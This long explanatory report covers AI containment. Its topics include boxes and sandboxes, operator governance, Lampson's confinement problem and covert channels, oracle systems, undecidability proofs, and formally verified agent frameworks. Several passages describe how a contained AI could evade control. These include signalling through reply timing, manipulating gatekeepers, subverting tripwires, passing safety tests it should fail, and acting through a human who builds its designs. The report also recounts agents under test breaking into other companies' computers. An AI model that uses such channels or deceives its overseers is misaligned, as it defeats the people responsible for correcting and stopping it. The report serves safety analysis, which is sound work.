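# Containing advanced AI, and whether a box is only as safe as the people who run and check it

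## What containment means, and the argument about who keeps the box

Containment is an AI safety strategy that aims to prevent serious harm by limiting what an AI system can affect. It relies on both barriers and the institutions that maintain them. The system runs in a restricted environment, which the literature calls a box, and can reach the outside world only through openings that people have chosen. The box includes the hardware, software, permitted connections and operating rules. The organisation that builds, runs and watches the box is its operator.

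For a long time the subject was mostly hypothetical. That changed in July 2026, when it emerged that AI agents under test at OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, had broken into other companies' computers, as Gioino recounts in *'We can't trust them completely'* (2026). (An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps, using tools such as a command line or a browser.)

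Discussion of such events tends to start with how strong the walls were and where the hole was. But a box also has people who run and check it. Its governance covers who may change the box, who watches it, who must hear of a breach, and who can order a stop. Some people hold that a box is only as safe as its governance. Others dispute this, and stating the claim exactly takes some groundwork.

### Running a system that nobody fully trusts

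Developers run AI systems they have doubts about because running a system is the main way to learn what it does. A modern AI model acquires its abilities in training, and developers cannot identify those abilities by reading the code. They give the model tasks and observe the results, which is called an evaluation.

*The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) describes a circular problem with testing. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means roughly a system as capable as a person across most kinds of task.) A test is meant to show whether a new system is dangerous, but if the system is capable enough, running the test could itself be dangerous. The paper gives the example of a system that has learned to seek the highest possible score at Super Mario Brothers. Human players have already found bugs in that game that let them skip levels and even run their own code.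 A very capable system would have no reason to treat such a bug differently from any other feature of the game. If the bug gave it access to the computer running the game, it would have no reason to treat that computer differently either. It could do all this without malice, because it would only be doing what its training rewarded.

A box can also hold a system that people want to use rather than study. Katja Grace considers this case in *Superintelligence 13*, her notes for a reading group on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). She points out that boxing may only buy time, since a less careful developer can build an unboxed rival. But she allows that this may be too pessimistic, because a controlled system might be almost as useful as one that shared its makers' goals, or might at least help them reach a more stable situation.

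Containment differs from alignment, which is the attempt to give a system goals that people find acceptable. In his book, Bostrom distinguishes "capability control", which limits what a system can do, from "motivation selection", which shapes what it tries to do, according to John Danaher's summary for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. Success at either containment or alignment would make the other much less important. Developers can pursue both, but Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI business, wants safety and containment to come before full alignment, LatestLY reported.

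### The parts of a box

Babcock and colleagues list six requirements for a container. It must block unintended channels, where a channel is any path by which information or effects cross the boundary. It must keep the system from altering its own logs, so that an engineer who inspects a run sees the computation that took place. It needs tripwires, which are checks that halt the system when it strays. Engineers must also be able to repeat a run exactly, restore the hardware to a clean state afterwards, and stop simultaneous experiments from communicating with one another. An air gap, the first precaution most people would think of, physically separates the system from any outside network. This reduces the number of channels but does not protect the test data or the hardware. In 2016 the three researchers knew of no available software that met all six requirements, though they believed engineers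 could build it by layering known techniques.

Commercial products now include a simpler form of containment, the sandbox, which is an isolated environment where an agent can run code or edit files without affecting the rest of the computer. Some vendors supply the sandbox, and others leave it to the customer. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares four large vendors and finds that OpenAI includes a sandbox in its toolkit for building agents. Anthropic's tool for operating a computer comes with a reference design, but the customer has to provide the sandbox. Customers of Amazon's Bedrock service also have to provide their own. The company that trained a model and the operator of the box around it can therefore be different organisations, and if a customer sets up the sandbox badly, containment is weak however careful the model's maker was.

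### Physical and informational confinement

In this report, confinement means the barriers around one particular system. Physical confinement limits the machines, networks and devices that the system can reach. A stair gate confines a toddler in this way, since the child can see, hear and shout through the bars but cannot get to the stairs. Informational confinement limits what a system can learn and what it can convey to people or machines outside. Jurors are often confined in this way. They go home every evening, but they may not read about the case or discuss it with their families.

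In Danaher's summary, Bostrom's examples for AI are a machine with no robotic arms or means of radio contact, and a system that receives typed questions and may answer only yes or no. Both kinds of barrier depend partly on people. The toddler cannot climb the gate but can ask an adult to open it, and a rule of silence works only on jurors who keep it. Bostrom expected this dependence to cause trouble, because people would have to pass the questions in and the answers out, and people can be manipulated. Someone who decides what may pass in or out of a box is called a gatekeeper.

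### Narrow and wide senses of the word

Some authors use "confinement" and "containment" as synonyms. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) instead defines confinement as restrictions in an AI's own hardware or software that limit its effect on the rest of the world. Containment is broader and includes any measure that keeps an AI from gaining a decisive advantage over humanity, including the use of other AI systems to hold it in check and measures taken by the rest of society. The definition of confinement covers restrictions whether or not they succeed, so an AI without outside connections counts as confined even in circumstances where some researchers argue that connecting it would be safer.

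Barrett and Baum were writing about superintelligence, an AI far beyond humans in every respect, and their threshold of world domination is much higher than anything a box has to prevent today. The division works just as well for ordinary agents. A block on network access is confinement, while a law requiring the operator to report a breach is containment in the larger sense. The larger sense is easy to overlook, and even their own model leaves society's containment measures out of the interventions it represents.

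Suleyman, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind, uses the word even more broadly. In *AI can be an extraordinary force for good* (Suleyman, 2023), an extract from his book on AI and synthetic biology, *The Coming Wave*, he describes containment as interlocking technical, social and legal mechanisms that control whole technologies. He warns against picturing a "magic box", except in extreme cases such as rogue malware or pathogens. In the interview behind Axios' *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman*, he gives airliners as an example of success and credits their safety to a very strict licensing regime. Airliners fly over cities all day, so a technology can be contained in Suleyman's sense without being kept in a box.

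The argument about keepers needs a sense between those extremes. It concerns particular systems in particular boxes, together with the institutions responsible for them.

### The argument in five premises

1. A useful box has openings. A perfectly sealed system can help nobody, and *Superintelligence 13* adds that even small interactions with the outside are hard to eliminate. Every question, answer, file or tool connection is an opening.

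2. People set the openings and change them. Babcock and colleagues put it in terms of mechanism and policy: the container enforces rules about whom the system may communicate with, and developers have to decide what the rules are. Developers may also break an air gap without meaning any harm, by adding a connection to get around a technical problem. The opening can widen through success as well. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, note that operators may expand a system's role over time, so restrictions on the first day are incomplete evidence of the boundaries that will hold later.

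3. Somebody must notice a breach and act on it. For human control to work, Sienicki and Sienicki write, the people responsible need enough information to recognise a problem, enough time to respond, and a workable means of stopping the activity. An organisation can have a perfectly good off switch and still lack one of the other two. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, thinks that information is the scarce item. She argues that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what the systems can do, and that nobody can contain what they cannot see.

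4. Those who decide often gain from opening the box. The tightest restrictions slow development and make the system less useful, and the costs fall on the same people who choose the restrictions. Bostrom suspected that some sponsors and developers would refuse to accept the loss of function, and that developers might grow impatient with tripwires that kept interrupting their work. Suleyman finds the same pull between countries, which want to restrain a technology and to own it, and he concludes that "advantage and control point in opposing directions".

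5. Outsiders cannot rely on a box that they cannot check. Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, told reporters in September 2026 that "we can't trust them completely to tell us about the safety of models", meaning the AI companies. He added that published evaluations may not have been representative of how the companies actually used the models, according to Gioino.

These premises imply that the safety of a box depends on how its operator behaves, and that outsiders who want to rely on the box need a way to check that behavior. An overseer is a body outside the operator that can inspect the box or impose consequences. Verification is the checking itself, which can be done by mathematical proof, technical measurement or inspection.

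The premise about gain is the easiest to attack, because an operator whose system breaks into another company faces embarrassment, lawsuits and perhaps new laws, which a sensible operator will weigh. The premise still holds if the gain from opening the box comes sooner and is more certain than the loss. That is common in business, but it may not always be true for every operator.

*On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) proposes that software should show users the "health" of an agent's sandbox, such as its age and any evidence of leakage. Many products already show that a sandbox exists, but not its condition. The paper acknowledges that nobody yet knows which measurements are best, and that poor ones could persuade users that a broken sandbox is sound. Outsiders who rely on poor measurements to check a sandbox may therefore be worse off than those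 who know they have none.

Bostrom described two problems of delegation. A sponsor hires engineers who may not serve the sponsor's interests, and the engineers build an AI that may not serve theirs. He considered the first a standard problem, familiar from company management, and concentrated on the second. A political scientist who commented under Grace's notes thought this sort of discussion lacked realism. The political scientist complained that the commenters kept writing "we" and "us", when even a single country has security agencies that keep secrets from each other and compete for turf and funding, and some will be more careful than others.

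### A weak reading and a strong one

"A box is only as safe as the people who run and check it" can mean two things. The weak reading is that good governance is necessary, because bad keepers will sooner or later defeat any walls. The strong reading is that governance is the weakest part of the box, so most of the risk comes from the keepers and spending money on better walls does little to reduce it.

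The five premises support the weak reading fairly directly, but they do not establish the strong one, because they don't cover how good the walls are. The arithmetic below, which uses invented figures, makes this clearer.

Suppose that the barrier around a system fails in 1% of years because of a technical flaw, and that the operator leaves the box open in 10% of years through haste or carelessness. If these events are independent, the probability that the box stays closed in a given year is 0.99 × 0.90 = 0.891, so it is open in 10.9% of years. If engineers made the barrier ten times better, so that it failed in 0.1% of years, the box would still be open in 10.1% of years (1 − 0.999 × 0.90). A tenfold improvement in the operator, with the original barrier, would reduce the figure to 2.0%.

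| Invented case | Barrier fails | Operator leaves box open | Box open in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good barrier, careless operator | 1% | 10% | 10.9% of years |
| The barrier improves tenfold | 0.1% | 10% | 10.1% |
| The operator improves tenfold | 1% | 1% | 2.0% |
| Poor barrier, careful operator | 10% | 1% | 10.9% |
| The operator improves tenfold | 10% | 0.1% | 10.1% |
| The barrier improves tenfold | 1% | 1% | 2.0% |

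The strong reading fails in the lower half of the table, where the two starting figures are reversed. When the barrier fails in one year out of ten, a more careful operator hardly helps, while a better barrier helps a great deal. The weak reading holds in both halves, because any barrier is worthless if the operator leaves the box open every year. Whether the strong reading is true of real boxes therefore depends on which half of the table they resemble, and we can only learn that from the record of real operators and breaches.

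The assumption of independence is doubtful, because an operator in a hurry will probably neglect the barrier too, but it makes little difference in this example. The total would be 10% if the barrier failed only in years when the operator had also left the box open, and 11% if the two failures never happened in the same year.

A more serious simplification is that the sum counts the breaches people cause but not the ones they stop. Barrett and Baum use a standard tool from accident analysis, the fault tree, which joins causes by OR where any one suffices and by AND where all must occur. (They put no probabilities in theirs because they considered the quantities too uncertain.) The table is an OR, since either a failed barrier or a careless operator opens the box. Harm then requires an open box AND a failure to notice and stop the breach in time. If the staff on watch stop nine breaches out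 of ten, harm occurs in about 1.1% of years in the case with the poor barrier, which is less often than after the tenfold improvement to the barrier. So improving governance can reduce the risk most even when the barrier is the weakest part of the box.

### The engineers' objection

Some researchers think that good engineering can make governance a secondary matter. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) draw on the control rods of a nuclear reactor, which fall into place by gravity when active control is lost and so don't depend on anyone's alertness. They want the same property in the software layer through which an agent acts on the world. Their method assumes nothing about the AI's goals or intelligence. It allows for any action the AI might attempt and proves mathematically that the layer will block every action its policy forbids. If such a proof covers the real system,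 the barrier contributes very little of the risk, even as AI systems become more capable.

Moon and Varshney say explicitly what their proof still requires people to take on trust. Somebody has to write the policy, and the proof cannot show that the policy is right. The guarantee also assumes that every effect on the outside world passes through the layer, which stops being true if a member of staff adds a second route. In terms of the calculation, they have greatly improved the barrier, but the operator's 10% remains. Their method could reduce that figure too, by making unauthorised changes harder, but not to zero as long as somebody has the authority to change the policy.

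The newsletter article *Safety or Smoke and Mirrors?* (2026) made a blunter version of the objection after the July breaches. It argues that politicians and companies responded to an engineering failure with audits, outside evaluators and legal duties, none of which addresses how engineers design sandboxes or manage vulnerabilities. It cites Dan Guido of the security firm Trail of Bits, who called OpenAI's case "a containment failure with the safeties turned off". The article may well be right about the remedies, but the safeties were off because someone at the operator had decided to run the test that way. Protocols for such tests are a form of governance, and the article itself lists them among the things that need repair. The disagreement is about whether outside auditors can improve these protocols or only the engineers on the spot can.

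### The objection from capability

The opposite objection is that no governance will suffice once a system is capable enough. Bostrom thought it virtually impossible to isolate a system perfectly, since any interaction with a human compromises the isolation, and he expected that a sufficiently advanced AI could subvert a tripwire in some way its designers had not foreseen. If he is right, the barrier's failure rate in the calculation climbs towards 100% as the system becomes more capable, and the share of breaches that staff catch falls towards zero, so a careful operator eventually becomes no safer than a careless one.

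Grace's notes cite the science writer Brian Clegg, who doubted that an AI would be so hard to switch off, since people could shut down the power station that supplied it if necessary. Babcock and colleagues respond to this kind of argument that a system that understands its situation may find ways around the switch. Neither side had such a system to test, and nobody has shown how capable a system would need to be to do this.

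The objection is compatible with the weak reading, because something can be necessary without being sufficient. If some systems are too capable for any available box, the keepers still have to judge whether a system is one of these before switching it on, and be willing to leave it off.

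## The confinement problem: closing off information as well as machines

Computer scientists were trying to confine programs long before they had a capable AI to confine. In the early 1970s, many customers might share one large computer, and a customer might need to run a program that belonged to someone else. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), Butler Lampson, a researcher at Xerox in Palo Alto, asked how the customer could stop that program from passing on what it learned. His three-page note is about information rather than machinery. He assumes that customers can already keep the program away from any file they have not offered it, so the remaining problem is that it could leak the files they do offer.

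### A program that must not report to its owner

A firm might work out its taxes with a program that another company wrote and still owns. The firm has to give the program its accounts, and the program can then harm the firm by getting the tax wrong or by sending the accounts to the program's owner. Lampson pointed out that a wrong sum leaves evidence the firm can use to claim compensation. A leak generally leaves no sign, so the firm may keep using the program for years.

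He sorted the possible leaks into three kinds of channel:

- Storage channels are places where the program can write and an outsider can later read, such as a file.
- Legitimate channels are outputs that the arrangement requires. The owner must get a copy of the bill, for example, and the program could encode part of the accounts in the figures.
- Covert channels are side effects that nobody meant for communication, such as the load that a program puts on a shared machine. They may be very slow, but Lampson noted that suitable coding can get a message through reliably as long as the effect is not zero.

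Lampson then looked for a rule that would close them all. The program must keep no memory from one use to the next, since otherwise it could store the accounts and hand them over when its owner next ran it. If it is also totally isolated, meaning it can't call any other program, it has no way to send a signal. But Lampson called total isolation "quite impractical" because programs depend on the operating system, which he called the supervisor. The supervisor opens their files and divides up processor time, and both services can carry a signal.

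Lampson therefore relaxed the rule. A confined program may call another program if the customer either confines that one too or trusts it. Nobody can confine the supervisor, so the customer has to trust it not to leak the data or help another program leak it. To justify that trust, the supervisor must block every possible channel. Lampson doubted there was a rigorous way to find them all in even a moderately complex system.

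For bills and side effects, Lampson proposed "masking", which lets the customer decide what goes into the channel. The customer works out the bill in advance from a published price list, and the owner may refuse the job. The supervisor makes the program's load on the machine follow the pattern the customer specified, if necessary by slowing the program down or giving the disk pointless work. Since this can use a lot of machine resources, he also offered a less demanding alternative, which was to accept some leakage and limit its rate.

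All of these rules still let Lampson's confined program tell its caller anything, because the caller supplied the data and has nothing to hide from himself. With an AI box, people worry mainly about the answer that goes to the authorised reader, which might be bad advice or a plan whose purpose the reader does not see. A box could meet all of Lampson's conditions and still deliver such an answer.

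### What the system knows about people

Lampson wanted to stop information from getting out. In 2010, the philosopher David Chalmers concluded that AI designers would also have to worry about information getting in. He suggested creating advanced systems inside a simulated world, where people could watch them act freely without the systems acting on our world. Ideally, the simulation would be "leakproof", with nothing escaping, but he gave up this ideal because people can't learn from a simulation without letting information out, and a simulation that nobody observes is pointless.

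Information that leaves the box is more dangerous if the system understands the people who receive it. A system that has read human writing can work out much about human psychology, and it may behave in whatever way persuades the observers to release it. Chalmers therefore advised designers not to talk to the system, to keep information about people away from it, and to remove quirks from the simulated world that would reveal something about its makers. He thought these precautions would still fail against a system far more intelligent than any person. He expected them to allow a period of observation for earlier systems, and he considered this approach safer than giving those systems bodies.

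Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, made the idea more practical by listing things that developers might withhold, including personal details of the researchers, books on psychology and salesmanship, and manuals for the hardware and software in the box. Security engineers usually distrust a defence that depends on the attacker's ignorance, but they thought a box was different because its developers control everything the system learns from. They also saw a drawback to withholding information, because a system that is supposed to learn what people value needs to know about people, and the same knowledge is useful for manipulating them.

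Developers of language models have since given up most of this control. They train the models on enormous amounts of public text, including plenty about psychology and salesmanship, so a model contains a lot of information about people before anyone puts it in a box. An operator can still withhold particulars, such as the names of the staff or the layout of the network. For more general information, the operator has to rely on limiting the model's output.

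### Systems that only answer questions

One way to limit output is to build a system that only answers questions, which researchers call an oracle. In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom found that even this narrow approach presents considerable challenges. A closely related paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, lists traps, manipulation and dependence among the dangers to the people who use an oracle. It nevertheless calls oracles "strictly safer than general AIs" and recommends further precautions. Dependence may be the hardest of these dangers to reverse, because an organisation that cannot do its work without the oracle's answers will be slow to switch it off, even if the switch works well.

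Yampolskiy (2011), in *Leakproofing the singularity*, took up Chalmers's problem and proposed a protocol for talking to a confined system. According to Babcock and colleagues, the protocol includes a scale that grades communication into levels by how much information is shared. Chalmers had mostly asked whether a box could be shut, whereas this scale lets an operator choose how far to open it.

Yampolskiy also defined a "safe question" as one that people could answer without the system's help. In his example, a scientist has two possible cures for cancer, each needing about three years to develop and test. The scientist thinks they are equally likely to work and asks the system which to try first. Experts would review such questions beforehand to make sure they were safe.

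If exactly one of the cures works, a scientist who chooses by tossing a coin will have it after four and a half years on average. A helpful system reduces that to three years. A system that always lies raises it to six, but an unlucky toss could have done the same. At best, then, the system saves a year and a half on average, which is well worth having but far short of the miracles people usually expect of superintelligence.

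Yampolskiy himself did not expect confinement to last. In *The AI containment problem*, an essay on the Institute of Art and Ideas website, he hoped only that the protocol would give researchers a little more time to find a permanent solution. Yampolskiy (2022) went further, arguing that advanced AI cannot be fully controlled, a claim related to the formal results on what can be proved about containment.

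### What an air gap leaves open

An air gap isolates a machine physically fairly well. Stray radio emissions can still escape, though Babcock and colleagues note that technology to block them exists and is mainly in military use. But somebody still types the questions and reads the answers, and the air gap doesn't limit how much information the answers contain.

The usual measure of that amount is the bit, which is the information in one choice between two equally likely possibilities. A system that gives one yes-or-no answer a day therefore conveys at most 365 bits a year.

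Written English is harder to measure, because much of it is predictable. For example, "u" almost always follows "q". Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had people guess the next letter of a passage, and in 1951 he estimated from their guesses that long stretches of English carry between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character. An answer of 1,000 words has about 6,000 characters, counting spaces. At one bit per character, it carries about 6,000 bits, as much as the yes-or-no system can convey in 16.4 years. Across Shannon's range, the equivalent is about ten to 21 years. The answer could carry several times more information if it did not have to read like ordinary English.

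The table compares four openings, each of which the operator uses once a day.

| Opening | Bits a day | Bits a year |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no, released at a fixed time | 1 | 365 |
| A choice from a list of 1,024 items | 10 | 3,650 |
| Yes or no, released in whichever minute the system answers | about 11.5 | about 4,200 |
| A 1,000-word answer | about 6,000 | about 2.2 million |

Two systems that can only answer yes or no have the same legitimate channel, but if one of them can choose when to reply, it also has a covert channel. A day has 1,440 minutes, so the system could send any of 1,440 signals by choosing the minute of its reply. Lampson's masking closes this channel by having the operator decide when the answer appears.

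A narrow output channel protects against persuasion, because an argument usually takes many words. At one bit per character, a year of daily yes-or-no answers comes to about 60 words. But the number of bits in an answer is a poor guide to its consequences. A single yes can lead someone to start a factory or cancel an evacuation, if they believe the answer and have the authority to act on it.

### "Safe, but useless"

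In *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute doubt that any opening can be narrow enough to be safe and wide enough to be useful. They write that it is easy to prevent an AI from having any effect on the world, for example by burying its computers in a dozen metres of concrete and letting nobody near them. The AI would then be "safe, but useless", because it could not cure cancer or invent anything, which is the sort of work its builders want it to do.

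They then imagine that the AI may talk to one person, Alice, who hopes to get a new technology out of it. She needs the AI because people could not have invented the technology by themselves, so she will have to do many things that she does not fully understand. The AI can then act in the physical world through her.

Yudkowsky and Soares stress that this does not depend on the AI's talking Alice into anything, although they think a clever enough AI probably could. She may be completely immune to persuasion and still build what it has designed. Nor do they think that she could check the design first. They compare the task to understanding a machine built by an advanced alien race with a strong incentive to trick her. (They also believe that companies won't keep their systems boxed in any case, which is a separate claim.)

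This argument that perfect safety is impossible is hard to fault, and Chalmers had reached much the same conclusion. But they go further and hold that safety is lost once the AI can affect the world at all. That would make the yes-or-no system as dangerous as the essay-writing system, which is hard to believe after the example of the two cures. The important questions are how quickly the danger grows as the AI is allowed to communicate more, and whether people can get something useful from it before the danger grows too large.

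### Narrow questions, checkable answers and limited use

The forum post *Why isn't AI containment the primary AI safety strategy?* claims that a properly contained AI should be of revolutionary use even if it is only somewhat aligned. This is a large concession, because Yudkowsky and Soares are talking about an AI that is not aligned at all. Better replies exist, but they work only for some tasks.

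Narrow questions put an exact limit on the danger. Suppose that experts list 1,024 chemical compounds and ask the system which to test first. A random choice would pick any particular compound once in 1,024 times, but the system can pick it every time. The ten bits in its answer can therefore multiply the chance of an outcome by up to 1,024, and each further bit doubles that factor. This applies to both good and bad outcomes, so to this extent Yudkowsky and Soares are right that no hands can serve only good purposes.

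However, the factor multiplies an existing chance of disaster. If no compound on the list could cause a disaster, the system cannot cause one by choosing from the list. This protection comes from the people who wrote the list, and it disappears when the answers are essays, because nobody can vet every possible essay in advance.

The second reply is that some answers are hard to find but easy to check. No existing computer can find the two prime factors of a large enough number, but anyone with a calculator program can check them by multiplying them together. If the operator requires the smaller factor first, only one answer will pass the check. The system can give that answer or fail to, but it cannot add anything else.

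A mathematical proof gives the system more choice, because most theorems have many possible proofs, though a program can check every step of the one it picks. Inventions are much harder to check. A clinical trial can show that a drug works and does no visible harm while the trial lasts, but Alice would need to know that the drug does nothing else, and a trial can't show that. So the reply works well for factors, fairly well for proofs and poorly for the miraculous technologies in the objection.

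Limiting what the box is used for avoids Alice's problem. Babcock and colleagues agree in their guidelines that containment is not a long-term solution. They want to use it for testing systems while developers work on more lasting safety methods, such as getting a system to learn human values or accept correction. A box used this way has to produce trustworthy test results, but nobody has to build anything the system designs.

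But a test result also comes out through the opening. Babcock and colleagues expect that a system that knows it is being tested will probably have an incentive to pass, even if it lacks the property the test is for. The result may be only a single bit, pass or fail, which is the smallest opening in the table, but it may still lead the developers to let an unsafe system out of the box.

### Who decides how wide the opening is

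Each of these replies still depends on human judgment. An expert has to judge whether a question is safe, and an operator has to decide whether to allow a one-word answer or an essay. Babcock and colleagues argue that the right policy depends on how intelligent the developers think the system is. Past some level, they say, it should not have two-way conversations with anyone, and past a higher level even its log files require great care. Developers have to estimate where those levels are before they have finished testing the system.

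People watching for a breach need to know what the system is doing, but, as the warning about log files shows, whatever they read about it is also an output. The 2017 guidelines mention that an alarm might have to conceal details of what set it off, in case those details were a message from the system to the staff. Operators therefore have to trade informational confinement against the staff's ability to understand an alarm, and no technical rule determines the right balance.

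Babcock and colleagues divide containment into light, medium and heavy by how much it burdens developers. Light measures include firewalls and ordinary sandboxes. Medium measures include preventing the system from accumulating information about its researchers between runs, and having live outside supervision that the operator tests with drills. Heavy measures include restricting the system to a few yes-or-no answers and putting the data centre somewhere very hard to reach. They expected competition to rule out heavy containment, because any developer who used it would fall behind.

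A change in informational confinement can be very hard to see from outside. Suppose the operator of a yes-or-no system decides to allow answers of 1,000 words. The locks, cables and air gap stay the same, so an inspector who examined only the equipment would rate the box the same before and after, although a single answer now carries as much information as more than sixteen years of yes-or-no answers. To notice the difference, the inspector would have to see the operating rules and some record of whether the staff follow them.

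In Lampson's arrangement, the customer decides how much leakage to accept and has good reason to be careful, because the accounts that might leak are the customer's own. An AI company that lets more information out benefits from the longer answers, but much of any harm may fall on people who have never used the system.

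## What can be proved about a box

A mathematical proof of safety would be worth more than any number of tests, because a test covers only the cases that somebody tried. Two published proofs about containment are compatible, though they seem to conflict. In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) proved that no method can determine, for every possible program, whether running it would harm people. Moon and Varshney proved that a piece of software keeps to its safety rules whatever the AI connected to it does. Both results can hold because the software only has to block certain actions when the AI attempts them, which doesn't require predicting what the AI will do.

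### Why no test for harm can be perfect

Alfonseca and colleagues divide the containment problem into two parts. The harming problem is to determine whether a given program, run on a given input, will harm people. The control problem is to block the program if it will harm people and allow it otherwise. Solving the harming problem makes the control problem easy, so they concentrate on harm. A solution to the harming problem must give the right answer in a finite time for every program and every input.

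Their proof relies on a result about whether programs finish. Some programs run for ever, such as one that counts upwards from 1 and stops only at a negative number. The halting problem is to find one method that can determine, for any program and input, whether the program will finish. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no such method exists.

The usual argument starts from the assumption that somebody has written a perfect checker. A programmer could then write a contrary program that takes a program's text as input and uses the checker to find out whether that program will finish when given its own text. The contrary program then does the opposite, running for ever if the checker's answer is "finishes" and stopping if the answer is "runs for ever". When the contrary program is given its own text, the checker's answer must be wrong, so the checker is not perfect.

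Alfonseca and colleagues connect this to harm as follows:

1. Take any program, T, that runs in isolation and so cannot harm anyone. Nobody needs to know whether T finishes.
2. Write a second program, the wrapper, which runs T and then does something harmful.
3. The wrapper reaches the harmful part only if T finishes. If T runs for ever, the wrapper is harmless.
4. Give the wrapper to a perfect test for harm. The result reveals whether T finishes.
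5. This would work for every T, so the test would solve the halting problem. Turing proved that to be impossible, so there is no perfect test for harm.

A perfect test for harm would immediately settle Goldbach's conjecture, which mathematicians have been unable to prove or disprove since 1742. The conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Let T check 4, 6, 8 and so on, and stop at the first exception. The wrapper is then only a few lines long, and it is harmful exactly when the conjecture is false.

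To apply the theorem to AI, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence could run any program, that its input could be as complex as the state of the world, and that it could take at least one harmful action. An agent with a command line can already write and run programs, within the limits of the computer's memory.

### What the theorem leaves open

The Max Planck Society's press release about the result is titled *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*, which is a much stronger claim than the theorem supports. The release's text gives the narrower finding that no single algorithm can determine whether an AI would harm the world.

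The theorem concerns a test that blocks every harmful program and allows every harmless one. An operator can block every harmful program by refusing to run anything. A more useful policy is to run only programs that come with a proof of harmlessness. An operator following this policy would refuse the Goldbach wrapper, which might have run harmlessly for ever, but would never run a harmful program as long as the proofs were sound.

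Alfonseca and colleagues accept that approximate solutions are possible, but conclude that these would still make some errors. The errors need not cause harm, because they could all be refusals of harmless programs. Alfonseca and colleagues object that this kind of caution would sacrifice usefulness. Formal verification, or proving mathematically that software has certain properties, works only for highly restricted programs, such as those for scheduling trains. They think a machine able to help with epidemics or climate change could not be restricted in this way. They may be right, but this is a version of the "safe, but useless" objection and does not follow from the theorem.

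Limits on time and memory also change the problem. If the operator switches every program off after an hour, a tester only needs to know what it will do in that hour, and can find out by running it in isolation for that long. Limited memory makes the halting problem solvable in principle. A machine with *n* bits of memory and no outside input has at most 2ⁿ possible states, so if it is still running after that many steps, it has repeated a state and will loop forever. Running that many steps is impossible in practice even for a machine with 300 bits, enough for about 37 typed characters, because it has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible states, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

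The time limit is more practical, but it solves only the computing part of the problem. An AI's effects depend on what people do with its output, so the tester would have to simulate the people too. The proof leaves people out by treating harm as a single instruction in the program, so predicting real harm is harder than the theorem suggests.

### Judging one system at a time

Within weeks, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge published *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), which points out that engineers only need to judge the particular programs they are interested in, not every possible one. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is predictable. Similarly, mathematicians can prove Pythagoras's theorem even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement.

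Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this reply, so they assume that a superintelligence can run arbitrary programs. CSER answers that engineers could build an AI that doesn't. People with pencil and paper can also carry out any program, as Turing observed, but they choose what to work on for reasons, which makes them partly predictable. CSER is right about the logic, but developers give agents a command line because running new programs is so useful, and the design CSER has in mind would give up some of that usefulness.

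People can solve individual cases of an undecidable problem, which is one that no general method can solve. The busy beaver puzzle is an example. The aim is to find, among very simple machines with a given number of internal states, the one that writes the most symbols before stopping. In 2021, Alfonseca and colleagues reported that the five-state case was still unsolved, because about 40 machines seemed to run for ever and nobody had proved that they did. An online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled the case in 2024 with a proof that a computer checked. This took decades, and an AI model is far more complicated than a five-state machine.

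Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, accepts that a fixed program for playing noughts and crosses is fully controllable and safe. His concern is the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, for which he thinks people can achieve only "safer AI", never complete safety. He considers partial safety inadequate because he believes human extinction is at stake. Alfonseca and colleagues note that people already run billions of programs without proof that none will start a nuclear war, though they doubt that the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence. They and Yampolskiy therefore disagree mostly about how much remaining risk is tolerable, which no theorem can settle. Although a small chance of failure might be a good reason not to build a system, it is a poor reason to leave out the box if somebody is going to run the system anyway.

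### Blocking an action without predicting it

Suppose an operator runs the Goldbach wrapper behind a software layer that blocks the harmful instruction. The wrapper tries to execute that instruction only if its search finishes, and the layer then blocks the attempt. The layer therefore does not need to determine whether the search will finish.

Moon and Varshney apply this idea to agents. An AI model produces text, and an agent framework turns the text into actions such as opening a file or calling another program. Their proofs cover only the framework, which is ordinary software that engineers can read.

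A toy rule, "no file outside this folder is written", is enough to explain the method:

1. Engineers list the actions that the AI can request. Here it can write a file, giving a location and some contents, or it can stop.
2. They state the rule formally. The location of every file that the software writes must be inside the folder.
3. They write the software so that it checks each request. If the location is inside the folder it writes the file, and otherwise it does nothing.
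4. For the purposes of the proof, they replace the AI with a stand-in that may return any action on the list, with any location and contents. Nothing in the proof may depend on which action it returns.
5. They prove that the rule holds at the start, which is easy because the software has not written any files.
6. They prove that if the rule has held so far, it will still hold after the next action, whatever that is. The software either writes inside the folder or writes nothing.

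The last two steps show that the rule holds at the start and that no action can break it, so it holds after any number of actions. An AI therefore cannot get a forbidden write through the layer, however capable it is.

The full method uses two models, one of the permitted behaviour and one of how the software operates. Moon and Varshney prove that every step in the second model matches a step permitted by the first. They write the models and the proof in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, then convert the verified code into Python, which many agents run in.

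### What they verified, and what it cost

Moon and Varshney chose PocketFlow, a very small framework that passes an agent from one step of its task to the next. They gave it four kinds of action and proved that three rules hold. The agent may read files only under its working folder, may call only tools on an approved list, and may take only a limited number of steps. The file rule covers only reading, so it doesn't rule out the writes that the toy rule forbids.

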